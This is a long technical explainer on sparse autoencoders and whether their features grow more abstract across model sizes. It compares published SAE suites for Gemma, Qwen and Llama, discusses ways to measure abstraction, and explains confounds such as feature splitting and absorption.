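# Do sparse autoencoder features become more abstract in larger models of the same family?

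## Sparse autoencoders and the suites that cover several model sizes

Developers usually release language models in families whose members have similar designs and training and differ mainly in size, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training sets). Google's Gemma 3 family runs from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Larger members do better at most tasks. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model computes between its input and its output, disagree about whether larger models are easier or harder to understand.

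A larger model has more layers and holds more facts, so there is more to interpret, and a method that works on a tiny model may fail on a big one. But a larger model also has more room to learn a concept in general form. A small model might need separate internal patterns for the English word "bridge", the Korean word, and an indirect description of a bridge, while a large model uses a single pattern for all three. If models do change this way as they grow, their internal patterns become closer to the concepts people use, and someone looking for a concept can find it in one place.

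The answer matters to safety researchers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists detecting hallucinations, explaining unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous agents among the hoped-for uses of sparse autoencoders, the method described below. A monitor that looks for one internal pattern is of little use if the pattern disappears when the user rephrases the request or switches language.

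The best-known evidence in favor comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model and worried that the method might fail on a production model, either for engineering reasons or because large models work differently. They applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, and found what they call highly abstract features. Many fire on the same concept in several languages, and some fire on both text and images. One feature for security vulnerabilities fires on both insecure code and general discussion of insecure code.

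This shows that the technique scales at least to Claude 3 Sonnet, but not whether features become more abstract as models grow. Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size, and the paper does not apply the same method to a smaller model from the same family. It compares Sonnet only with the one-layer model, which differs from it in nearly everything. Testing the claim requires several models from one family, with comparable sparse autoencoders trained on each.

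### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called its activation vector. For Meta's Llama 3 family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vector length of 4,096 in the 8B model (8 billion parameters) and 8,192 in the 70B model. The vector passes through 32 layers in the 8B model and 80 in the 70B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Earlier layers can influence later ones only through the residual stream, so most work comparing models records activations there.

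Any one of the 4,096 numbers, or any one neuron inside an MLP, tends to rise for many unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Templeton and colleagues take as a starting point. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers, and a model represents far more concepts than its vector has numbers. This is possible because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two such directions interfere only slightly, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few concepts are present at any one token. Because every number takes part in a great many directions, the numbers are hard to interpret one at a time.

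### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions. Researchers run the language model over billions of tokens of text, save the activation vectors from one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few parts. The language model does not change.

Take an activation vector $x$ of length $n$ and a dictionary of $M$ features, with $M$ normally much larger than $n$. The encoder computes one score per feature:

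$$z = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$$

$W_{enc}$ is a learned table of weights with one row for each feature, and $b_{enc}$ is a learned list of offsets. Most of the scores belong to features that have nothing to do with the token at hand, so a selection rule sets them to zero. Under the top-k rule the SAE keeps the $k$ highest scores, say 50, and discards the rest. Google DeepMind's suites use a rule called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

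$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature with a threshold of 2 stays at zero when its score is 1.9 and takes the value 2.1 when its score is 2.1. The older ReLU rule, which Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet, sets every threshold to zero.

The decoder then adds up the directions of the surviving features, each weighted by its activation:

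$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ has the same dimension as $x$, so a feature amounts to a direction plus a rule for when it fires. Lieberum and colleagues call these dictionary entries "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts the language model represents. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both, but the distinction matters because an SAE can miss a concept or split it in a way the model does not.

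Training adjusts the weights, offsets and thresholds to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The other term counts the features that are not zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the SAE could spread every vector over thousands of features, and no single feature would need to mean anything. The average count over many tokens is called L0. Because the count changes in whole steps, it has no useful gradient for training, so Lieberum and colleagues substitute an approximate gradient near each threshold. Top-k SAEs avoid the problem because $k$ caps the count at every token. Anthropic's version penalised the total activation of the features instead of their number.

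No SAE rebuilds its input perfectly. Researchers usually report the share of variance in the activations that the SAE fails to explain, and how much worse the language model predicts text when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token. That was enough to find many interesting features, but the unexplained variance, up to 35%, could include some of the model's abstract representations. Lieberum and colleagues caution that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

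Training does not name the features, so people read the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, or have a language model write a short description from those texts, called an automatic label. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although Anthropic trained the SAE on text alone. A feature for transit infrastructure covers trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

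The researcher's choice of dictionary width $M$ affects the result, because a wider dictionary tends to break a broad feature into several narrow ones (feature splitting). The stated width can also overstate the number of working features, because some are dead, meaning they hardly ever fire. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the features, respectively, were dead. So the largest dictionary had about 12 million working features.

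### The Gemma and Qwen suites

Training SAEs on every layer of a model takes a lot of computation and storage. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Most researchers therefore depend on suites that others have published, and can compare only the model sizes those suites cover.

Gemma Scope (2024) covers Gemma 2 in its 2B, 9B and 27B sizes. The two smaller models have SAEs on every layer, at the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The 27B model has them only on the residual stream of three layers. At a width of 16,384, a researcher can compare the 2B and 9B models at any depth. The only width available for all three sizes is 131,072, and the 2B model has it only at layer 12.

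The suite allows a comparison of all three model sizes at one depth, exactly halfway up each model. Lieberum and colleagues count layers from zero, so layer 12 of the 2B model is the 13th of 26 layers, layer 20 of the 9B model is the 21st of 42, and layer 22 of the 27B model is the 23rd of 46. Each of the three SAEs was trained on 8 billion tokens of text and comes in several versions with different L0, so one can choose versions whose L0 roughly matches across sizes. The suite doesn't support a three-size comparison at any other depth, which is a real limitation if abstract features appear earlier or later in a bigger model.

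*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of these gaps. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), a hundredfold range in parameters. Every layer of every model has SAEs at widths of 16,384 and 262,144, each with a low and a high L0 target. Four layers per model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have SAEs at more widths, up to about a million features on the residual stream. Each SAE also has a counterpart for the instruction-tuned version of the model. A few settings have repeat runs from different random seeds, which can show how much two SAEs differ by chance alone.

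The training recipe is the same at every size, with some changes from the earlier suite. A penalty pulls L0 towards a chosen target $L_0^*$ instead of merely discouraging high values:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^*\right)^2$$

The team also used a form of Matryoshka training, in which nested portions of the dictionary each have to rebuild the activation on their own, and a penalty on features that fire very often. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive form of that penalty eliminates every feature that fires on more than 10% of tokens, so very general features above that limit are absent by design at all five model sizes. A comparison between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 would mix up these differences in how the autoencoders were trained with differences between the models.

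Even within Gemma 3, the released SAEs are labeled by L0 range rather than exact value. The "small" label covers 10 to 20, so two SAEs that share it can differ in L0 by a factor of two. The release also does not compare feature abstraction across model sizes. Its automated interpretability scores cover only the 1B model, and its list of open problems includes matching features between layers but not between model sizes.

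*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with top-k SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. Five of the models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all of the parameters. For these, the Qwen Team kept the expansion factor (dictionary width divided by vector length) at 16, so width grows with vector length, from 32,768 features for the 2B model to 81,920 for the 27B. Comparing dense models with different vector lengths therefore also means comparing dictionaries of different widths. Comparisons with Qwen3.5-27B have a further mismatch, because its SAEs come from the instruction-tuned model and the rest come from base models, which have not had instruction tuning.

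The remaining two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of a large network. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same vector length as the dense Qwen3-1.7B, 2,048, and both have SAEs with 32,768 features and $k = 50$ on every layer. Their SAEs therefore match in width, expansion factor and L0, as do those of the 2B and 35B models in the Qwen3.5 series. But the models in each pair differ in architecture as well as size, so a difference between their features could come from either.

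Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS group, is a similarly ambitious suite, but its 256 SAEs cover only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, across all layers and sublayers.

| Suite | Model | Layers with SAEs | Dictionary widths | L0 | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | 16k and 65k; 32k to 524k at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12, 19 | several per SAE | JumpReLU, L0 penalty |
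| | Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | 16k and 131k; 32k to 524k at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20, 31 | several per SAE | same |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22, 34 of 46 | 131k | several per SAE | same |
| Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M | all; sweep at 5, 9, 12, 15 | 16k and 262k; sweep 16k to 1M | targets 10 and 100; sweep 10, 50, 150 | JumpReLU, L0 target, frequency penalty, Matryoshka |
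| | Gemma 3 1B | all; sweep at 7, 13, 17, 22 | same | same | same |
| | Gemma 3 4B | all; sweep at 9, 17, 22, 29 | same | same | same |
| | Gemma 3 12B | all; sweep at 12, 24, 31, 41 | same | same | same |
| | Gemma 3 27B | all; sweep at 16, 31, 40, 53 | same | same | same |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-1.7B | all 28 | 32k | 50 and 100 | top-k |
| | Qwen3-8B | all 36 | 64k | 50 and 100 | top-k |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | all 24 | 32k | 50 and 100 | top-k |
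| | Qwen3.5-9B | all 32 | 64k | 50 and 100 | top-k |
| | Qwen3.5-27B (instruct) | all 64 | 80k | 50 and 100 | top-k |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | all 48 | 32k; 128k | 50; 100 | top-k |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | all 40 | 32k; 128k | 50; 100 | top-k |
| Llama Scope, by OpenMOSS | Llama 3.1 8B | all 32 | 32k and 128k | set by k | modified top-k |

### What exists for other sizes of Llama

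Llama allows only a weak size comparison, because the available SAEs cover one layer in each of two models and there are several differences besides size. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents an SAE for layer 19 of the 8B model and another for layer 50 of the 70B model. The models have 32 and 80 layers, so both SAEs sit about 60% of the way up. Goodfire trained both on activations from the instruction-tuned models, using the chat conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

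The widths also appear to match, though the 70B width is inferred. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which uses the 8B SAE, gives that SAE's width as 65,536. The 70B SAE's file on Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* page is 4.3 gigabytes, which is the size of an encoder and a decoder of 65,536 by 8,192 numbers each, at four bytes per number. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, also has a page for feature number 65,445 in the 70B SAE, which is close to the end of a dictionary of 65,536.

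But L0 is 91 for the 8B model and 121 for the 70B, and the two models belong to different Llama releases, 3.1 and 3.3. A bigger problem is that Goodfire deliberately deleted features. Its model cards for both SAEs mention removing toxic features before release. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 30% of features were removed from the 8B SAE and 3.5% from the 70B SAE, dead features included. If the same shares hold for the public files, about 46,000 features remain in the 8B dictionary and 63,000 in the 70B. The deletions were also not random, since most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crime. A test of how each model represents such content would therefore be missing a different number of relevant features in each dictionary.

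EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has SAEs for a narrower range of model sizes, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. It trained the 8B set, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, on about 8.5 billion tokens of web text, according to the set's page. An expansion factor of 32 on a vector of 4,096 gives 131,072 features. The name of the 1B SAE includes the same width, 131k, but EleutherAI published it without a model card, so a user would have to work out the layers, L0 and training text from the files.

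Other people have also published SAEs for the 1B model. *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* covers all 16 layers of the instruction-tuned version with 32,768 features and $k = 32$. Llama Scope has a dictionary of that width at every layer of the 8B model, so these are the only two sets of published Llama SAEs here that would allow a comparison of two model sizes at every depth. However, Llama Scope is for a base model, and different people trained the two sets with different recipes. A user named chanind has also published residual-stream SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, but only for layers 0 to 8. None of these releases includes the 3B model.

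*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of both the 8B and the 70B Llama models with the same settings, which in principle suits a size comparison. But each dictionary was only as wide as the activation vector, with 4,096 features for the 8B model and 8,192 for the 70B, so there were no extra features to separate overlapping concepts. The paper also describes a tiny penalty on the L2 norm of the activations, which shrinks them without pushing them to exactly zero and so gives little assurance that each feature represents one concept. Comparing the Llama models at several depths with wide enough dictionaries would require new SAEs.

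## What "more abstract" can mean and how it is measured

"Abstract" has no agreed definition in this field, so a researcher with comparable SAEs for a small and a large model still has to decide what to measure. Templeton and colleagues used the word for several abilities, including firing in many languages and covering both examples and general discussion of an idea. A larger model could gain one of these without the others, so it helps to separate four properties: surface invariance, sharing between languages, generality, and having one meaning.

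### Four properties and how to test them

A feature is surface-invariant if it fires on the same meaning whatever the wording, script or language. The test is to rewrite a text that makes the feature fire, keeping its meaning, and check whether the feature still fires. A surface-invariant feature for bridge closures would fire on both "the bridge is shut" and "nobody can drive across the river today". Features that look conceptual can fail this test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked features of Gemma 3 4B by how well they picked out reasoning text. Particular tokens or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of the top features, and the paper found no genuine reasoning feature.

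A feature is shared between languages if it fires on the same content in two or more of them, so testing for sharing requires only translations. Sharing is a weaker property than surface invariance, which implies it. For example, a feature for the numeral 1969 may fire in English, French and Korean newspapers because the digits look the same in all three, but not fire on "the year of the first moon landing".

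Generality is the breadth of cases a feature covers. A feature for animals is more general than one for dogs, and the two should nest. The animal feature should fire almost whenever the dog feature does, while the dog feature fires on only some of the texts about animals:

$$P(f_{\text{animal}} > 0 \mid f_{\text{dog}} > 0) \approx 1, \qquad P(f_{\text{dog}} > 0 \mid f_{\text{animal}} > 0) \ll 1$$

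*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies a test of this kind to spelling, with words starting in "s" as the broad concept and words starting in "st" as the narrow one. The relation holds if the broad feature fires on at least half of the tokens that belong to the narrow concept. For image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. It finds the lowest category that contains all the image classes that activate a feature, then scores how high that category is in the hierarchy and how well the feature captures it. A hierarchy works for concepts like dogs and animals, but people would struggle to agree on one that includes sarcasm or a request for help.

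The nesting test has a known problem called feature absorption. The penalty on active features favors leaving a mathematics feature off when an algebra feature already implies mathematics. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) use the same example in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* to explain why broad features can have gaps where a narrower feature takes over. A general feature in the SAE can therefore look less general than the corresponding concept in the language model.

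A feature's generality alone is also weak evidence about a model, because it can depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a dictionary of 34 million features. In a dictionary of 1 million, they found a broader feature for popular tourist attractions, which fires on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Both features come from the same layer of the same model. Someone who found the broad feature in a large model and the narrow one in a small model could easily attribute the difference to the models when it came from the dictionaries.

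A feature is monosemantic if a single description fits all the texts on which it fires. Researchers test this by sampling those texts and counting how many fit the description. Templeton and colleagues tested a few features by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each against a rubric. The texts that activated a feature strongly all closely matched its proposed meaning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly on other monuments, so whether it counts as monosemantic depends partly on whether weak activations are included.

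### Cases where the properties come apart

A feature that fires on French text regardless of topic has one meaning but is not shared between languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) argues that SAEs contain features tied to particular languages. Such features make sense because a model has to keep track of the language it is reading and writing. A larger model might well have more shared features for concepts and more features for individual languages, and an average over all features would hide both changes.

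The opposite extreme is a feature that fires on nearly everything. It passes every test of surface invariance and of sharing between languages, but it carries almost no information about the content. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, found one in Gemma 2 9B that is active on 99% of tokens in a large text collection, although its automatic label is "mathematical or programming notation".

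They ran into it while using SAE features to match entries between databases, ontologies and formal proofs. One task was to match a Chinese term for a fee with the English "fee for conference". That single feature supplied 53% of the similarity between the two, but it also fired on the wrong candidates, and the right answer came 40th. The researchers then gave each feature a weight that falls as the feature becomes more common:

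$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{N}{1 + n_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of entries and $n_i$ is the number on which feature $i$ fires. A feature that fires on every entry gets a weight of zero. With the weights, a feature labeled "fees and payment structures" supplied 88% of the similarity, and the right answer ranked first. Across ten tasks, features active on more than 1% of tokens made up 56% to 91% of the unweighted similarity and at most 6% of the weighted similarity. An unweighted comparison of two sets of features can therefore mostly measure what all texts have in common.

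A feature for emotional language is general, since it covers joy, anger and grief. Whether it is also monosemantic depends on whether "emotional language" counts as one meaning or several. The activations don't determine how finely to divide meanings, so a study of model size has to fix its list of meanings in advance. Otherwise, if a language model writes a new label for each feature and happens to write broader labels for the large model, that model's features will appear more monosemantic because of the labels alone.

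### Overlap between two active sets

The most common measure compares the features that fire on two texts. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, which later sections draw on for its results on three sizes of Gemma 3, defines the active set of a text $s$ at layer $\ell$ as the features with nonzero activation on its last token. The Jaccard overlap of two texts $s$ and $u$ is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one:

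$$F_\ell(s) = \{\, i : f_i^{(\ell)}(s) > 0 \,\}, \qquad J_\ell(s, u) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \quad \text{with } A = F_\ell(s),\ B = F_\ell(u)$$

Suppose an English sentence and its Korean translation each activate 20 features and share 11. The two sets together contain 20 + 20 − 11 = 29 different features, so the overlap is 11/29, or about 0.38. Karne's texts activated 22 features on average at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, so 20 is a realistic number.

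On its own, 0.38 is hard to interpret, because unrelated sentences also share features. Suppose two unrelated sentences activate 20 features each and share 5. Their overlap is 5/35, or about 0.14. This is the random-pair baseline, and the useful quantity is the overlap above it:

$$\Delta_\ell = \overline{J_\ell(s, s_{\text{same meaning}})} - \overline{J_\ell(s, s_{\text{unrelated}})}$$

The bars stand for averages over many pairs. In the example, the difference is about 0.24. The five shared features in the baseline reflect things the sentences have in common, such as language, register, or ending in a full stop, since two sets of 20 features drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,384 would share only about 0.02 features on average. The unrelated sentence must therefore resemble the original in everything except content. Karne's unrelated sentences are in the same language and script as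 the sentences they replace and within three words of their length.

Subtracting the baseline removes most of the distortion caused by features that fire on everything. If 4 of the 20 features in each set are such features, removing them lowers the translation overlap to 7/25, or 0.28, and the unrelated overlap to 1/31, or 0.03. The difference is still about 0.25, but the ratio rises from under 3 to almost 9, so differences are safer than ratios when comparing models whose SAEs have different numbers of very common features.

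Jaccard overlap also falls when the two sets differ in size, even if the larger set contains every feature in the smaller one. If one text activates 20 features and its translation activates the same 20 plus 20 more, the overlap is only 0.5. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports the share of the original text's features that stop firing in an altered version, and the share of the altered version's features that are new. In this example, those shares are 0 and 0.5. They are worth reporting for translations into languages that split into many more tokens. Jaccard overlap is undefined if neither text activates any feature.

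Two choices in the definition could distort the results. Counting any nonzero activation might give too much weight to features that barely fire. This seems a minor issue with JumpReLU SAEs, since at layer 31 the median active feature was 1.67 times above its threshold and only 11.6% were within a tenth of it. Using only the last token matters more, because that token's activations may carry little information about a concept from the middle of the sentence. But the alternatives were worse in Karne's tests. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens pushed the overlap close to 1.0 for every pair, and averaging over tokens gave erratic results across layers.

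### Miss rate

Overlap describes a whole set of features. The miss rate describes particular ones: how often does a feature chosen for a concept fail to fire when the same content appears in another form? Karne's formula for a written form $c$ is

$$MR_\ell(c) = \frac{1}{|P_\ell|} \sum_{(i,s) \in P_\ell} \mathbf{1}\left[\, i \notin F_\ell(s_c) \,\right]$$

where $P_\ell$ is a list of pairs, each consisting of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$ whose content it fired on, and $s_c$ is that sentence written in form $c$. The bracket counts 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If 50 such pairs produce 12 misses in Korean, the miss rate for Korean is 0.24.

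A feature that always fires has a miss rate of zero, so features must also be tested on unrelated text. The features Karne tested were fairly selective, firing on 4% to 23% of unrelated sentences, depending on the layer and language.

Tian and colleagues measure what they call sensitivity, which is nearly the reverse of the miss rate. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of those that did activate it, so the failures do not seem to be due simply to poor imitation. A feature can also miss many cases even when its label predicts its firing well. In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an automatic label with a prediction score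 of at least 0.9, and 82 of those fired on half or fewer of the similar texts. This method only tests texts that resemble the known examples, so a feature could have perfect sensitivity in English and never fire in Korean.

A feature can miss a sentence even when the model hasn't lost the concept. Karne notes that a broader feature may fire instead, in which case the model still represents the content but less specifically. He also inspected 60 misses by hand. The feature's label at least partly fit its strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the rest, the feature had been responding to something else in the English and Russian versions, so the label was wrong about the sentence and the miss is little evidence about the concept.

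### Scores for automatic labels

A label score measures how well a feature's automatic label predicts where it fires, and researchers use it as a stand-in for having one meaning. There are several versions, which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare. In simulation, a language model reads only the label and predicts the activation $\hat{a}_t$ at every token $t$. The score is the correlation with the real activation $a_t$:

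$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In detection, the language model reads whole passages and judges whether each one activates the feature. If $d^+$ is its judgment of a passage that does and $d^-$ its judgment of one that doesn't, the score is

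$$\text{AUC} = P(d^+ > d^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(d^+ = d^-)$$

so 0.5 is chance. Fuzzing marks some tokens in a passage and asks whether they are the ones the label describes. Purity checks whether the strongest activations are confined to the labeled concept.

These scores can differ widely for the same feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one Gemma 2 9B feature that scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, and another that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scores also depend heavily on the procedure. For simulation on a small model, Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another little or no more than expected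 by chance. Detection was the most stable of the four scores. A comparison between model sizes would need the same labeling model, texts and prompts for every size, and several random draws to show how much the scores vary between draws.

Even a stable label score doesn't measure abstraction. A feature that fires only on the word "the" would score highly because it is easy to describe. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that average label scores can be surprisingly similar for a trained model and one whose parameters are still random, although the trained model's features are visibly more abstract. A rough measure of how widely a feature's firing spreads over different tokens did distinguish the two models. That measure would also favor a feature with several unrelated meanings, so it can't replace the other measures.

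A low score can also mean that the feature has no topic to describe. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked whether the output tokens each feature promotes form a coherent group, such as "cold", "ice" and "frozen". Only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B passed. The test is strict and favors features tied to a few words, so a feature for an abstract idea with no fixed vocabulary could fail it. But some features may mainly direct the model's attention between tokens, and no description of a topic will fit those.

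### Whole active sets or one chosen concept

Comparing whole active sets doesn't require picking a feature, and it estimates how much of a layer's representation survives translation or rewording on average. But it can't show whether the feature for a particular concept survives. If the sentence in the worked example is about a bridge, the 11 shared features might include one for bridges, or they might represent the past tense and news style while the bridge feature is among the 9 that changed. A larger model could have a higher average overlap because it shares more grammar and style features, even if its bridge feature still activates only in English.

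Answering the question about a given concept requires following that concept through every model size. Feature numbers can't be used to do this, because feature 412 in one SAE has no relation to feature 412 in another. For a concept such as bridges, the researcher would need to write texts about bridges in several wordings and languages, along with unrelated texts, and use some of them to find the feature in each model that best separates the two groups. The remaining texts then give a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each size. If no single feature in the small model separates the groups well, that must count as a failure for the small model.

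Karne's miss rate comes close to this, but its list of pairs includes a feature only if it fired on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and the list has to be drawn up separately for each model. A concept whose feature in the small model fires only on English never enters that model's list, which could make the small model look better than it is.

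## What has to be held fixed when model size changes

A comparison between model sizes is fair only if the SAEs are comparable, and dictionary width is the hardest setting to make comparable. The broad tourist-attractions feature and the narrow Golden Gate Bridge feature, both from Claude 3 Sonnet, showed how much width matters. Several studies have since examined how it changes the features an SAE learns.

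### Feature splitting

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) illustrate feature splitting with punctuation in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A small dictionary might have one feature for all punctuation marks. A wider one might have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and no general punctuation feature. The wider dictionary still contains the information, because the directions for the three marks share a punctuation component. But someone who searches it for a punctuation feature would find none, and could wrongly conclude that the language model has no such concept.

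Some splits are harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features that has one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Together they cover the same tokens as a single "starts with L" feature, and a researcher can easily combine them.

Larger SAEs also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with a method they call stitching, mostly on GPT-2 Small. They compared the direction of each feature in a larger SAE with every direction in a smaller one, and classed the feature as novel if its closest match had a cosine similarity below 0.7. Adding novel features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had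 been missing that information. Adding the other features tended to make reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same content twice. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Some features in wide dictionaries combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes separately. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each color and one for each shape. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each pair, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active feature per object instead of two. To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini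 was given the descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the original feature out of five, it was right 73% of the time, against 20% by guessing. The parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a complete list of indivisible features. They tested only two fairly small models and no very wide dictionaries, but if they are right, there is no correct width at which to compare a 1B model with a 27B model.

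### Feature absorption

In absorption, narrower features take over some of the cases where a broad feature should fire. This is harder to notice than splitting, because the broad feature stays in the dictionary and looks normal.

Chanin and colleagues found an example in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on tokens that start with "s" and seems to be a good detector of them. It doesn't fire on "short", which has a feature of its own. The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two directions, one for the word and one for its first letter:

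$$x = d_{\text{short}} + d_{\text{s}}$$

An SAE with one feature for each direction would need both to reconstruct $x$, and would incur the penalty $\lambda$ twice. But it can change the direction of the "short" feature to $d_{\text{short}} + d_{\text{s}}$ and leave the first-letter feature off, which gives the same reconstruction with half the penalty. This never causes an error, since "short" always starts with "s".

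To confirm that this nesting causes absorption, the researchers built artificial data from four known directions. When the four appeared independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one direction appeared only with another, the feature for the more common direction stopped firing whenever both were present. In the real SAE, after they removed the first-letter component from the "short" feature's direction, switching that feature off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

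Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. They measured it only on spelling, and only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers attention has moved the letter information to another token and the test no longer works. But Bussmann and colleagues found the same pattern in features based on word meaning, in a tiny model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

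Absorption damages broad features, which are the ones that matter for a study of abstraction. A feature for bridges might fire on most sentences about bridges but miss those that name a famous bridge with its own feature. Its miss rate would then rise even though the language model represents "bridge" in both cases. Because the amount of absorption depends on width and L0, absorption alone could make one model look less abstract if the two SAEs are poorly matched.

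### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, is meant to protect the broad features. The features have a fixed order, and the first $m$ of them must rebuild the activation without help from the rest, for several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra term that helps prevent dead features. Bussmann and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If the feature for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for "Lily" comes later, the general feature has to keep firing on "Lily" because the first group must represent that name without the specialized feature.

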